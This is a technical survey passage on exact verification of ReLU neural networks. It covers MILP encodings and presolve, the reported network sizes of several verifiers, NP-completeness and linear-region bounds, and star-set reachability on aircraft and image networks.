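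The published times don't always agree. Lomuscio and Maganti write that the digit query took "just over 2 secs", but their table lists 8.54 seconds. Maganti writes "just over 8 secs", so the 2 is probably a mistake. For Cart 1, Lomuscio and Maganti give a time of more than 0.01 seconds, while Maganti gives at most 0.01. They also say the acrobot queries took up to 45 seconds, although the slowest took 47.28.

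### Why there are fewer binary variables than ReLUs

Maganti's published algorithm adds one binary variable per ReLU without checking any bounds, so the cart network should have 48 binary variables and the acrobot network 232. Lomuscio and Maganti do not explain why the table lists fewer.

The most likely reason is presolve, in which a MILP solver simplifies a program before searching. Presolve can remove the binary variable of any neuron whose phase the constraints already determine.

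The numbers in the table support this explanation. The four acrobot queries have between 152 and 192 binary variables, but each has exactly 417 more continuous variables than binary ones. In the pendulum queries, the difference is always 113. Each removal of a binary variable therefore coincides with the removal of one continuous variable. Presolve would have this effect if it fixed a neuron's phase and then used the resulting equation to eliminate another variable.

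According to Maganti, the software creates one binary variable for each hidden neuron and three continuous ones, for its sum, its ReLU output and the error term ε. With one more continuous variable for each input and output, the digit network should have 4,608 + 3 × 128 + 10 = 5,002 continuous variables and 128 binary ones. The table lists exactly these numbers, so presolve apparently removed none of them.

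The news classifier has binary inputs, and Lomuscio and Maganti fixed all but 50 of them. Counting the same way gives 3 × 512 + 46 = 1,582 continuous variables and 512 + 50 = 562 binary ones. The table lists 1,546 and 526, which is 36 fewer of each. Presumably presolve settled the phases of 36 hidden neurons, which would leave 476 binary variables for phases and 50 for inputs.

Presolve does not find every fixed phase. The input set of Cart 1 is a single state, so running the network once would determine all 48 phases, yet 31 binary variables remain after presolve. The number of neurons whose phase varies over the input set can therefore be much lower than the number of binary variables in the table.

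### Binary variables and solving time

Maganti noticed that queries with more binary variables tended to take longer on the acrobot and pendulum networks. Across the whole table, though, the number of binary variables is a poor guide to the time:

- Acrobot 4 has 11% more binary variables than Acrobot 3 (192 compared with 173) but took 14 times as long.
- The digit query has 128 binary variables and took 8.54 seconds. The Mountain Car queries have 115 to 118, and none took more than 0.06 seconds.
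- The Reuters query has almost three times as many binary variables as Acrobot 4 and took less time.

Lomuscio and Maganti name the size of the input region as one of the most important factors, along with the numbers of variables and constraints. This fits the acrobot results. Maganti describes the input set of Acrobot 3 as a large part of the state space and that of Acrobot 4 as a very large part. Neither query has a solution, so the solver had to rule out the whole region both times. The two queries also have different output requirements, so the size of the region may not explain the whole difference.

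Maganti was surprised that Mountain Car took about as little time as the cart and pendulum networks, even though it has more variables. He suggests that a network with only two inputs may not require much search, or that the queries were too simple.

The size of each linear program probably accounts for some of the digit query's running time. The digit network's hidden layer has 4,608 × 128 = 589,824 incoming weights, whereas the whole acrobot network has 11,640.

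Lomuscio and Maganti conjecture that the Reuters query took longer than the digit query because its inputs are binary. But the Reuters network also has four times as many ReLUs, and two queries are not enough to separate these causes.

### The claim of "more than 500 with ease"

Lomuscio and Maganti compared their results with those of Katz and colleagues, whose experiments went up to 300 ReLU constraints, and said that their technique could handle "more than 500 with ease". They criticized the Gurobi runs by Katz and colleagues but not Reluplex itself. They added that a detailed comparison would have to wait until Katz and colleagues released all their data.

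Only one of the 18 queries supports the figure of 500. It concerns the Reuters network, which has 512 ReLUs in a single hidden layer. Lomuscio and Maganti fixed 950 of its 1,000 inputs and asked for an output that they knew some input could produce. The solver only had to find suitable values for the remaining 50 inputs, not prove that none exist, and it took 40.30 seconds.

They also say that reachability analysis is "not applicable" to the two classifiers, which they included only to see how the method scales.

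Their largest control network has 240 ReLUs, fewer than an aircraft network has. It is also the largest network on which they established that a query has no solution, in Mountain Car 1 and 2. Katz and colleagues proved properties of the aircraft networks over wide ranges of real-valued inputs. Those networks have six hidden layers, compared with one in the Reuters network and two in Mountain Car. The paper on the control networks doesn't name the machine used, so even the run times are hard to compare.

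The Reuters result shows that Gurobi can solve a program with more than 500 binary variables in under a minute when the query is favourable. This does not establish that the method would outperform Reluplex, or even be practical, on the aircraft networks, where Gurobi performed poorly with a similar but looser encoding.

The claim does not establish an upper limit for the method either. Maganti writes that he tried a wide range of problems, hoping to find one that ran poorly. All of them ran well, so he could not tell whether the method had a performance problem.

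### 500 queries on a network with 21 ReLUs

Ehlers ran a much better controlled test of Gurobi, though on a small network. The network predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, using six inputs that describe their relative position, speed and direction. It has 40 linear neurons, then a layer of max-pooling neurons that each output the largest of four values, and finally 21 ReLUs, two of which form the output layer.

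The number of ReLUs understates the size of the search, because a solver also has to choose which of four values each max-pooling neuron passes on. If the groups of four do not overlap, there are ten groups, which add as many combinations as 20 more ReLUs would.

Ehlers tested how far the inputs could move before the prediction changed. For each of 100 example situations, he started with the interval from 0 to 0.05 for the perturbation radius and halved it five times to reach the precision he wanted, for a total of 500 queries. He ran them on a single thread of a 1.6 GHz Intel Core i5-4200U laptop processor, with a limit of one hour per query.

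Ehlers's own tool, Planet, uses one solver to choose the phases and another to solve linear programs that check whether the phases chosen so far are still possible. Before the search, Planet builds a linear approximation of the whole network, which includes the triangle relaxation of every ReLU. Ehlers tested Gurobi and Yices both with and without the constraints from this approximation.

Without the constraints that Planet computed, both solvers were too slow for practical use, and Gurobi was the slowest of the five set-ups. Adding the constraints made Gurobi the fastest, slightly ahead of Planet on most queries, even including the time Planet needed to compute them.

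The network, the queries, the machine and the solver stayed the same, so the extra constraints must account for the improvement. Katz and colleagues had concluded from their experiments that general-purpose tools such as LP solvers could not verify neural networks. Ehlers's results suggest that the encoding was at least partly responsible for the solvers' failure, although he did not repeat the test on the aircraft networks.

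The experiment also shows that a ReLU count alone is a poor guide to how hard a query is to solve. Gurobi struggled with many queries on a network with 21 ReLUs, but it found a solution for Lomuscio and Maganti's 512-ReLU network in 40 seconds.

### From hundreds of ReLUs to over 100,000

Tjeng and colleagues list four earlier complete verifiers that use a MILP solver: those of Lomuscio and Maganti, Cheng and colleagues (2017), Fischetti and Jo (2018), and Dutta and colleagues (2018), whose tool is called Sherlock. None of the four had published code, so Tjeng and colleagues could not run them. Instead, they removed features from their own tool, MIPVerify, one at a time to estimate how much worse an approach would perform without each feature.

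According to their papers, Cheng and colleagues and Sherlock both use interval arithmetic to bound each neuron's sum, then use a single constant per neuron. Switching to a single constant sharply slowed MIPVerify in the test described in the previous section.

The estimate for the older tools is rough because they also differed from MIPVerify in other ways. Tjeng and colleagues include Lomuscio and Maganti in this group, but Maganti's software uses a single M for the whole network, which is looser still. He advises setting it as small as each problem allows.

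The largest early figure comes from MIPVerify. Tjeng and colleagues report verifying properties of networks with over 100,000 ReLUs, which they call several orders of magnitude more than any complete verifier had handled before. Their figure is about 200 times the 512 ReLUs of the Reuters network and more than 300 times the 300 ReLUs of an aircraft network. If "several orders of magnitude" is taken literally, Cheng and colleagues and Sherlock would have handled roughly 1,000 ReLUs or fewer.

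The experiments used eight 2.2 GHz processors and 8 GB of memory, and most had a limit of 1,200 seconds per input. This hardware was modest, so the large figure did not come from unusual computing power.

Their networks and queries differed greatly from those of Katz and colleagues. The networks classified small images, and the largest was presumably a residual network, in which some connections skip layers. It had nine convolutional layers, followed by two ordinary layers of 4,096 and 1,000 neurons.

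Convolutional layers produce large ReLU counts because every filter has one ReLU at each position in the image. Tjeng and colleagues' digit classifier has 4,804 ReLUs, and 3,136 of them are in the first layer, where 16 filters each cover 14 × 14 positions. Each of these first-layer ReLUs depends on only 16 pixels, whereas in an aircraft network, every ReLU after the first hidden layer depends on all 50 neurons in the previous layer.

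Each query tested whether a small change to one image could alter the network's answer. In such a small region, most ReLUs are always active or always inactive, so the solver has to decide the phase of only a fraction of the 100,000 ReLUs.

Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and settles only some of its queries. A claim that a tool can verify a network of a certain size may therefore mean that it settled every query or only some of them.

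For one digit classifier, with a perturbation radius of 0.1, they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exist for the rest. The results behind Katz and colleagues' figure of 300 are less complete, because Reluplex timed out on five combinations of network and property.

### What each number counts

| Reported size | Source | What the number counts | Queries behind it | Machine and time limit |
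|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 20 | Pulina and Tacchella, as cited by Ehlers and by Katz and colleagues | neurons in sigmoid networks | safety checks on a piecewise-linear approximation | not given in the later accounts |
| 21 | Ehlers | all ReLUs, but not the max-pooling neurons | 500 robustness queries | laptop processor, one thread; 1 hour |
| 240 | Lomuscio and Maganti | all ReLUs in their largest control network, of which 115 to 118 kept a binary variable | four queries, two without a solution | desktop processor; no limit stated |
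| 300 | Katz and colleagues | all ReLUs in each of 45 networks | ten properties over wide input ranges, with five timeouts | machine and limit not stated; 4 hours for the solver comparison |
| "More than 500" | Lomuscio and Maganti | 512 ReLUs in one hidden layer; the 526 binary variables include inputs | one query with 50 free inputs and a known solution | desktop processor; no limit stated |
| Over 100,000 | Tjeng and colleagues | all ReLUs, most of them with a phase that the small input region already fixes | small changes to single images | eight 2.2 GHz processors; usually 1,200 seconds per input |

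## Worst-case growth and the number of linear regions

Reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues argued when they introduced Reluplex. Sälzer and Lange (2021) write in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that the poor scaling of exact verifiers is therefore not very surprising. But NP-completeness only describes how the hardest queries behave as networks grow. The work for a particular network depends on how many of the 2ⁿ phase patterns of its n ReLUs can occur, which depends strongly on its number of inputs.

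### What NP-completeness implies

A problem belongs to NP if every yes-answer has a short certificate, like the list of phases for a reachability query, that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time procedure can convert any instance of any problem in NP into an instance of it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A verifier that answered every reachability query in polynomial time would therefore also solve many scheduling and routing problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

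If P ≠ NP, no exact verifier can guarantee polynomial time on every network. This does not establish at what size queries become hard, whether any given network is hard, or whether a solver must try all 2ⁿ phase patterns. Katz and colleagues expected poor worst-case performance but noted that solvers for other NP-complete problems often do reasonably well in practice.

### From a logic problem to a network

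The hardness proof starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause in a list true, where each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". An example is "a or b or not c". Katz and colleagues translate such a list into a network as follows:

1. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. The negation of x becomes 1 − x.
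3. A clause with the three values p, q and r becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + r)). This is 0 if all three values are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1.
4. The output adds up the clauses. With m clauses, it equals m only if all of them are true.

If the inputs could only be 0 or 1, the output m would then be reachable exactly when the list has a solution. Linear inequalities can't restrict an input to these two values, because they define a convex set, and any convex set that contains 0 and 1 also contains 0.5. Setting every input to 0.5 gives p + q + r = 1.5 in every clause, so the network would count every clause as true even when the list has no solution.

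Katz and colleagues therefore attached a small extra network to each input, which was meant to reject values that are not close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange found that it accepted every value between 0 and 1. They replaced it with

z = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which equals |x − ½| − ½ and is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Adding the requirement z = 0 for each input makes the proof work. Katz and colleagues repaired the same step in a slightly different way in a later version of their paper.

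The original argument that reachability is in NP also had a gap. Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the certificate, without showing that a suitable input can be written with polynomially many digits. Sälzer and Lange avoided this problem by using the ReLU phases as the certificate.

### Simple networks are hard too

Sälzer and Lange then looked for restrictions that might make reachability easy. It stays NP-hard under each of the following:

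| Restriction on the network | Constraints in the query |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer of ReLUs and one output | Limits on individual inputs and outputs |
| At most one input with a nonzero weight per ReLU | Limits on individual inputs and outputs |
| All weights and biases are −c, 0 or d, for any fixed positive rational numbers c and d | Limits on individual inputs and outputs |
| All weights and biases are −c or c, for any fixed positive rational number c | Any list of linear inequalities |

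Except in the single-layer case, the proofs also use linear neurons in the hidden layers. Setting c = d = 1 shows that networks can be hard to verify even when every weight is −1, 0 or 1, so rounding the weights to a few values does not remove the worst case.

The single-layer network has a short formula. For k variables, its output is

Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ max(0, 1 − (p + q + r)),

where the first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the first sum is at most k/2, and it reaches k/2 only when every input is 0 or 1. Each false clause then subtracts 1. The output k/2 is therefore reachable exactly when the list of clauses has a solution.

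The network that encodes a 3SAT formula needs two ReLUs per variable and one per clause. A formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses therefore gives 300 ReLUs, as many as an aircraft network has. Modern 3SAT solvers solve formulas of that size almost instantly, so a network can belong to an NP-hard family and still be easy to verify.

*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends the single-layer result from the particular input box used in Sälzer and Lange's proof to any polyhedron with nonzero volume. The new proof needs only queries about whether the output can exceed a fixed threshold. The paper describes the case of one hidden layer and one output as previously open, although Sälzer and Lange's theorem already covers a version of it.

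### Adding random noise to the weights

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that some networks remain hard to verify even after a small random change to every weight. The difficulty therefore does not always depend on exact coincidences between weights, which trained networks are unlikely to contain.

The proof uses a network with four ReLUs per clause, whose largest output is one third of the number of clauses that can be true at once. It relies on an earlier result that even distinguishing lists of m clauses that can all be true at once from lists in which at most 90% can is NP-hard. The largest output is therefore m/3 for lists of the first kind and at most 0.3m for lists of the second. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of m/60 on each side.

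Soltanalian then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. The expected change in the output is less than 0.01m. Both the margin and this change grow in proportion to m, so the margin remains larger however big the network is. The noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8).

A verifier with polynomial expected running time on all such noisy networks would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP. Researchers consider such an algorithm about as unlikely as a fast deterministic one. Even with the noise, the theorem concerns networks built to be hard to verify, and Soltanalian states that it does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

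### Most phase patterns never occur

A linear region is a set of inputs on which every neuron stays in one phase, so the network is a single linear function there. The number of linear regions can be far smaller than 2ⁿ because the neurons' phases all depend on the same inputs and can't vary independently.

In a network with one hidden layer of n ReLUs and a single input, each neuron changes phase at no more than one point. These n points divide the line into at most n + 1 intervals, so at most n + 1 phase patterns occur. With two inputs, each neuron changes phase along a straight line. The k-th line crosses at most k − 1 earlier lines, which cut it into at most k pieces, and each piece divides one existing region in two. Starting from one region, n lines therefore produce at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions.

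For d inputs, each neuron changes phase on a flat surface of dimension d − 1, and the largest possible number of regions is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of n. For 300 ReLUs in one layer, this gives:

| Inputs | Largest possible number of regions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 301 |
| 2 | 45,151 |
| 5 | about 2.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
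| 300 or more | 2³⁰⁰, about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

With five inputs, 2³⁰⁰ overstates the number of cases by a factor of about 10⁸⁰. When there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum equals 2ⁿ, so the advantage disappears.

### How depth changes the count

In a deeper network, the first hidden layer divides the input space into regions. Within each region, the next layer's sums are linear functions of the inputs, so this layer can divide the region again in the same way. The bounds for the layers therefore multiply.

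An aircraft network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. Each layer can divide a region into at most 2,369,936 parts, so the network has at most 2,369,936⁶ regions, about 1.8 × 10³⁸. This bound is far below 2³⁰⁰ but about 10²⁸ times the bound for the same 300 ReLUs in a single layer.

Some deep networks do produce very many regions. Take a layer that computes

2 max(x, 0) − 4 max(x − ½, 0)

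for an input between 0 and 1. The result rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, so it covers the interval from 0 to 1 twice. Feeding it into an identical layer doubles the number of linear pieces. Ten such layers use 20 ReLUs and produce 1,024 pieces, whereas 20 ReLUs in one layer could produce at most 21. One ReLU in each layer is always active, which leaves ten whose phase can vary. All 2¹⁰ combinations of their phases occur, even though the network has only one input.

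### Does fixing the number of inputs make verification tractable?

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that enumerates the network's linear regions. It goes through the network one layer at a time and records, for each region, the inequalities that define it and the linear function the network computes there. It then answers the query by solving one linear program per region and output constraint.

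For a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of at most n neurons, the running time is

n^(Ld) × a polynomial in the size of the network and query.

If d and L are fixed, the bound is polynomial in n, but the exponent can be very large. For the aircraft networks, L × d is 30, so doubling the width of every layer could multiply the bound by 2³⁰, about a billion.

A better algorithm might confine the effect of the number of inputs, d, to a separate factor, so that the power of n does not depend on d. Problems with such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable. Froese and colleagues show that reachability has no such algorithm, even with a single hidden layer, unless a widely believed assumption in complexity theory is false. Their proof takes the problem of choosing one point from each of k groups so that every two chosen points are connected, and translates it into a network with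 k inputs, however many points each group contains.

Going through all the regions is essentially the best possible approach in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. For a fixed number of layers, the power of n in the running time must then grow in proportion to the number of inputs. If the depth can grow, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even for a network with one input.

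A small number of inputs therefore helps most when the network is also shallow. These are worst-case results, but a query over a small input set may intersect very few of the possible regions.

### Following the set through the layers

Several tools go through the regions in practice. They compute the reachable set, which contains every output the network can produce from the input set, and then check whether any of these outputs is unsafe. The reachable set is a union of polyhedra, which are sets defined by linear inequalities.

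Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, describe an early reachability algorithm. For each polyhedron that enters a layer of n neurons, it tries all 2ⁿ phase patterns of that layer and keeps the ones that give a nonempty result. They tested it on a random network with three inputs, each between −1 and 1, and seven hidden layers of seven ReLUs each. The number of polyhedra grew from 20 after the first layer to 1,250 at the output, far fewer than the 2⁴⁹ (about 5.6 × 10¹⁴) phase patterns of the 49 ReLUs. The computation took 1,238 seconds on one laptop core and 705 seconds on four.

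Trying every activation pattern in a layer is practical with seven neurons, which have 128 patterns. A 50-neuron layer of an aircraft network has 2⁵⁰ patterns, about 10¹⁵, and the algorithm would have to try all of them for each polyhedron, even if only a few are possible.

Tran, Musau and colleagues (2019), in *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, avoid this by treating one neuron at a time:

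1. Apply the layer's weights and biases to the set.
2. Use linear programs to find the smallest and largest value of each neuron's sum over the set.
3. If the sum is never negative, leave the set unchanged. If it is never positive, replace that neuron's value with zero.
4. If the sum can have either sign, split the set at zero. Keep the positive part and replace the neuron's value with zero in the other part.
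5. Pass all the resulting sets to the next neuron.

A set splits only when it crosses zero, so the number of sets depends on the patterns that occur. The tool also discards a polyhedron if the other half of the split contains it. This method was tested on five of the aircraft networks, using a four-core computer. In the table, the two numbers after "N" identify the network, and the properties follow Katz and colleagues' numbering. The tool confirmed the property in all six queries.

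| Property | Network | Polyhedra in the reachable set | Time (s) | Seconds per polyhedron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | N2,4 | 345 | 4,638 | 13 |
| 3 | N2,9 | 188 | 2,138 | 11 |
| 3 | N5,9 | 107 | 1,037 | 10 |
| 4 | N2,9 | 16 | 249 | 16 |
| 4 | N3,8 | 295 | 3,283 | 11 |
| 4 | N5,7 | 34 | 523 | 15 |

Every network has 300 ReLUs, but the longest run took almost 19 times as long as the shortest. The time per polyhedron varied much less, between 10 and 16 seconds, so the number of polyhedra explains most of the difference. The two queries on N2,9 are an especially clear example because they differ only in the input set. The last two layers usually took more than half the time, since they receive the most polyhedra and each has more constraints.

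### Star sets

Multiplying a polyhedron by a weight matrix is expensive if the computer stores it as a list of inequalities on the neuron values, because it has to work out new inequalities. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2019), in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, store each set in a different form, which they call a star. A star consists of all points

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, with Cα ≤ d,

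where c is a centre, the v's are fixed directions, and the α's are variables that satisfy the linear inequalities Cα ≤ d. Applying a layer's weights changes only the centre and the directions. Splitting the set at a neuron adds one inequality on the α's.

The two-ReLU network from the first section, with v between −1 and 1, shows how this works. The input set is v = α with −1 ≤ α ≤ 1, and the two neurons have the sums α and −α. Splitting at the first neuron gives two stars:

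- For α ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs α. The second neuron's sum is −α, which is never positive, so it outputs 0. The network's output is α.
- For α < 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs −α. The network's output is −α.

Two stars describe the network's full behavior, although two ReLUs have four phase patterns. The variable α still refers to the input, so adding the constraint that the output is at least 0.5 to both stars gives every input that satisfies it, namely 0.5 ≤ α ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ α ≤ −0.5. A solver that stops at one counterexample would report only one of these inputs.

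For an input box, the number of α's equals the number of inputs and does not grow from layer to layer. Each linear program for an aircraft network therefore has five variables, whereas the MILP relaxation described earlier has several hundred. A star can gain at most one inequality per ReLU, but N ReLUs still produce 2ᴺ stars in the worst case.

### Results on the aircraft networks

Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran the method on a cloud computer with 90 cores. Over 17 queries, it was on average 19 times as fast as Reluplex, which uses only one core. On the 11 queries about property 3, the method took between 6 and 44 seconds.

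Much of this advantage came from the hardware. For property 3 on network N2,8, Reluplex took 653 seconds. The star method took 790 seconds on one core, 80 seconds on ten and 31 seconds on 90. It ran almost ten times as fast on ten cores as on one because each star can be processed independently, but going from ten cores to 90 made it only 2.6 times faster. The older polyhedron method took 1,153 seconds on 90 cores, so storing the sets as stars also made a large difference.

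The comparison for property 2 is less certain. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list five networks that satisfy it, whereas Katz and colleagues found only one. The two groups may have tested different versions of the property.

A later test with four cores gives a better idea of the method's efficiency. *NNV* (2020), which describes the software that contains these methods, reports results for all 45 networks. Checking property 3 took 1,371 seconds in total, or about 30 seconds per network, which was 21 times as fast as Reluplex. Checking property 4 took 470 seconds, or about 10 seconds per network, which was 25 times as fast. Four cores can explain at most a factor of four, so the rest of the speedup presumably comes from the method and its implementation.

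Properties 3 and 4 both cover small input regions, with the other aircraft between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away. On N2,8, the reachable set for property 3 consisted of 421 stars, compared with the bound of 1.8 × 10³⁸ for the whole input space. Wider regions, such as that of property 1, are harder to verify. Property 1 took 1,481 seconds on N1,1, even with 90 cores. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) tested properties 1 to 4 and found NNV's exact method very efficient on properties 3 and 4. However, it reports that the method failed to complete some of the work, presumably on the wider regions of properties 1 and 2.

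Computing the whole reachable set takes more work than finding one counterexample, but the tool can then check other properties of the same input region with little extra computation. For example, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues made up a stricter property for N2,8 and found that 60 of the 421 stars violated it. Constructing the complete set of inputs that caused the violations took less than a second.

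The tools can also avoid splitting by applying the triangle relaxation to each unstable neuron. This keeps a single star but adds one variable and three inequalities for each one. For property 3, *NNV* reports that this took 52 seconds for all 45 networks but left 16 undecided.

### Why images defeat these methods

A small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. If all of them can change, the region bound for a hidden layer of n ReLUs is 2ⁿ for any n up to 784, so the geometry no longer rules out any phase patterns. Each star also has 784 variables instead of five, which makes every linear program larger.

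Tran, Musau and colleagues first tested digit classifiers in which only seven pixels could change, each by up to 0.7. On four cores, their polyhedron method took 142 seconds for a network with 141 neurons and 223 seconds for one with 250, but it did not finish within ten minutes for one with 1,000. Limiting the changes to seven pixels was therefore not enough to make that last query practical.

The star-set experiments aimed to find the largest perturbation radius at which the classification stays the same when all 784 pixels can change. The search finished within an hour only for the smallest of five networks, which had 140 neurons, and timed out for those with 250, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. The radius for the 140-neuron network was 0.0036, less than one step on the usual 0–255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

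This limit applies to methods that construct every region, not to exact verification in general. Tjeng and colleagues used a branch-and-bound search, which can discard many phase patterns at once. It took only seconds per image on their robustly trained digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, even though every pixel could change.

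## Neuron bounds and how many ReLUs stay undecided

The digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs has up to 2⁴⁸⁰⁴ phase patterns, yet Tjeng and colleagues answered the query for over 95% of test images without splitting on any neuron. Before the search began, their tool computed bounds that fixed the phase of about 97% of the ReLUs. The number left undecided depends on how the verifier computes the bounds, how large the input set is, and how the network was trained.

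### Why a stable neuron needs no binary variable

In the encoding with separate bounds, a = 1 makes a neuron active and a = 0 makes it inactive. If the verifier has proved that x is never negative, it can drop a, because choosing a = 0 adds no solutions. That choice would force y to be 0, and since y must be at least x, x would also be 0. Choosing a = 1 already allows this solution, since it sets y = x. By the same argument, a = 1 is unnecessary when x is never positive.

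This also removes a source of error from the LP relaxation, which is exact for a stable neuron. For an unstable neuron, the relaxation is a triangle with area u|l|/2, which shrinks to zero as either bound approaches zero.

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025), a paper on tightening bounds during the search, notes that settling one unstable neuron halves the worst-case number of subproblems. Settling ten divides that number by 1,024.

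### Interval, LP and MILP bounds

The two-ReLU network shows how a better bound can settle a neuron. Its hidden neurons are h₁ = max(v, 0) and h₂ = max(−v, 0), with v between −1 and 1. Suppose a neuron in the next layer has the sum

s = h₁ + h₂ − 1.5.

Interval arithmetic uses only the ranges of h₁ and h₂, which are both [0, 1]. It therefore bounds s to [−1.5, 0.5], so the neuron counts as unstable.

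A linear program that maximises s also includes v. The triangle relaxation gives h₁ ≤ (1 + v)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − v)/2. Adding these gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 for every v, so s is at most −0.5 and the neuron is always inactive.

An LP cannot settle every such neuron. Add a hidden neuron h₃ = max(v + 1, 0), which is always active and equals v + 1, and consider the sum

t = h₂ − h₁ + h₃ − 1.25.

Since h₂ − h₁ = −v, t is −0.25 for every input. But at v = 0 the relaxation allows h₂ = 0.5 with h₁ = 0, which gives t = 0.25. Ruling this out requires a MILP that keeps the binary variables of h₁ and h₂.

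| Method | Bounds on s | Bounds on t |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −1.5 to 0.5 | −2.25 to 1.75 |
| LP | −1.5 to −0.5 | −0.75 to 0.25 |
| MILP | −1.5 to −0.5 | exactly −0.25 |

Cheng and colleagues used MILPs to bound neurons, as did Fischetti and Jo. This can be slow in deep layers because each MILP contains the binary variables of all earlier layers. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a verifier can stop such a computation at any time and keep the best bound proved so far. Their own experiments used no bounding method slower than LPs.

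### Progressive tightening

Once the verifier knows that s is at most 0, it gains nothing from learning how far below zero s lies, because the neuron's output is 0 in any case. Tjeng and colleagues use this fact to avoid unnecessary linear programs. Their procedure, progressive bounds tightening, handles each ReLU as follows:

1. Compute an upper bound on the neuron's sum with interval arithmetic. If it is at most 0, the neuron is always inactive, so stop.
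2. Compute a lower bound with interval arithmetic. If it is at least 0, the neuron is always active, so stop.
3. Solve an LP for a better upper bound, and stop if it is at most 0.
4. Solve an LP for a better lower bound, and stop if it is at least 0.
5. If the bounds still lie on both sides of zero, give the neuron a binary variable and use the best bounds in its encoding.

For s, the procedure solves one LP and stops at step 3. For t, it solves two LPs and still has to add a binary variable. It solves no LPs for a neuron that interval arithmetic settles.

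The verifier likewise stops tightening the bounds on the output scores once those bounds rule out a rival label. Tjeng and colleagues also suggest adding intermediate steps, using methods that take more computation than interval arithmetic but less than LPs.

### The effect of removing each feature

To measure how much these bounds help, Tjeng and colleagues removed one feature of MIPVerify at a time. For every test image, each version had to decide whether the digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs has an adversarial example within 0.1 of the image. Times are means per image, and the solver had a limit of 1,200 seconds.

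| Feature removed | Total (s) | Computing bounds (s) | Solving the MILP (s) | Timed out | Median subproblems | Mean subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.52 | 3.44 | 0.08 | 0% | 0 | 1.91 |
| Progressive tightening | 7.77 | 7.66 | 0.11 | 0% | 0 | 1.91 |
| Restricted input set | 57.96 | 1.49 | 56.47 | 0.47% | 65 | 649.63 |
| Separate lower and upper bounds | 4,598.15 | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 3.00% | 105 | 1,279.06 |

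Without progressive tightening, the tool used LPs from the start instead of trying interval arithmetic first. This roughly doubled the time, but the mean number of subproblems stayed at 1.91. The LPs that progressive tightening skips would not have removed any binary variables.

Without the restricted input set, the tool bounded each neuron over all possible images, with each pixel ranging from 0 to 1, and added the limit of 0.1 around the particular image only afterwards. Most of the bounds can therefore be reused for other images. Computing them once took 3,593 seconds, which the table leaves out, and the remaining work on bounds took 1.49 seconds per image.

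Saving about two seconds added more than 56 seconds to the solving time. The question and its correct answer were the same, but many neurons that keep one phase near a particular image can take either phase over the set of all images. The solver therefore started with more binary variables and looser relaxations, and had to examine about 340 times as many subproblems.

Replacing the separate bounds with one constant per neuron, M = max(−l, u), had the largest effect, and 97% of the total time went into computing bounds. The LPs for later neurons include the relaxations of earlier ones, so the looser encoding affects the bounds as well as the final search. The network has 1,668 ReLUs after its first layer. Bounding them takes at most 3,336 LPs, plus a few for the output scores, so each LP must have taken more than a second on average. Tjeng and colleagues do not explain why the LPs were so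 slow.

### From 107,496 ReLUs to 1,906

Tjeng and colleagues' largest network classifies small colour photographs and has 107,496 ReLUs. With a perturbation radius of 8/255, they proved that on average 96,122 of them were always active and 9,468 always inactive. That left 1,906 possibly unstable ReLUs, less than 2% of the total, so the MILP needed about that many binary variables for phases instead of 107,496.

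2¹⁹⁰⁶ is still far too many cases to check, so for the mean time to be 15 seconds, the relaxation must also have been tight enough to answer most queries directly. The solver did not split at all for at least half of the images, and it solved at most one subproblem for 90% of them.

The network's poor accuracy also made the task easier. It misclassifies 72.93% of the unaltered test images, and each of those is already a counterexample, so only the other 27% or so need a robustness check. The solver timed out on 0.31% of all images, or about 1.1% of the correctly classified ones if, as seems likely, all the timeouts came from that group.

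The table compares this network with five digit classifiers. "Certified" training uses a relaxation to compute a guaranteed upper limit on the network's worst error within the radius, then minimises that limit. "Adversarial" training uses altered images found by an attack.

| Network and training | Radius | All ReLUs | Possibly unstable | Share unstable | Labels eliminated | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
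| Residual, certified (LP) | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 1.8% | 6.94 | 15.23 |
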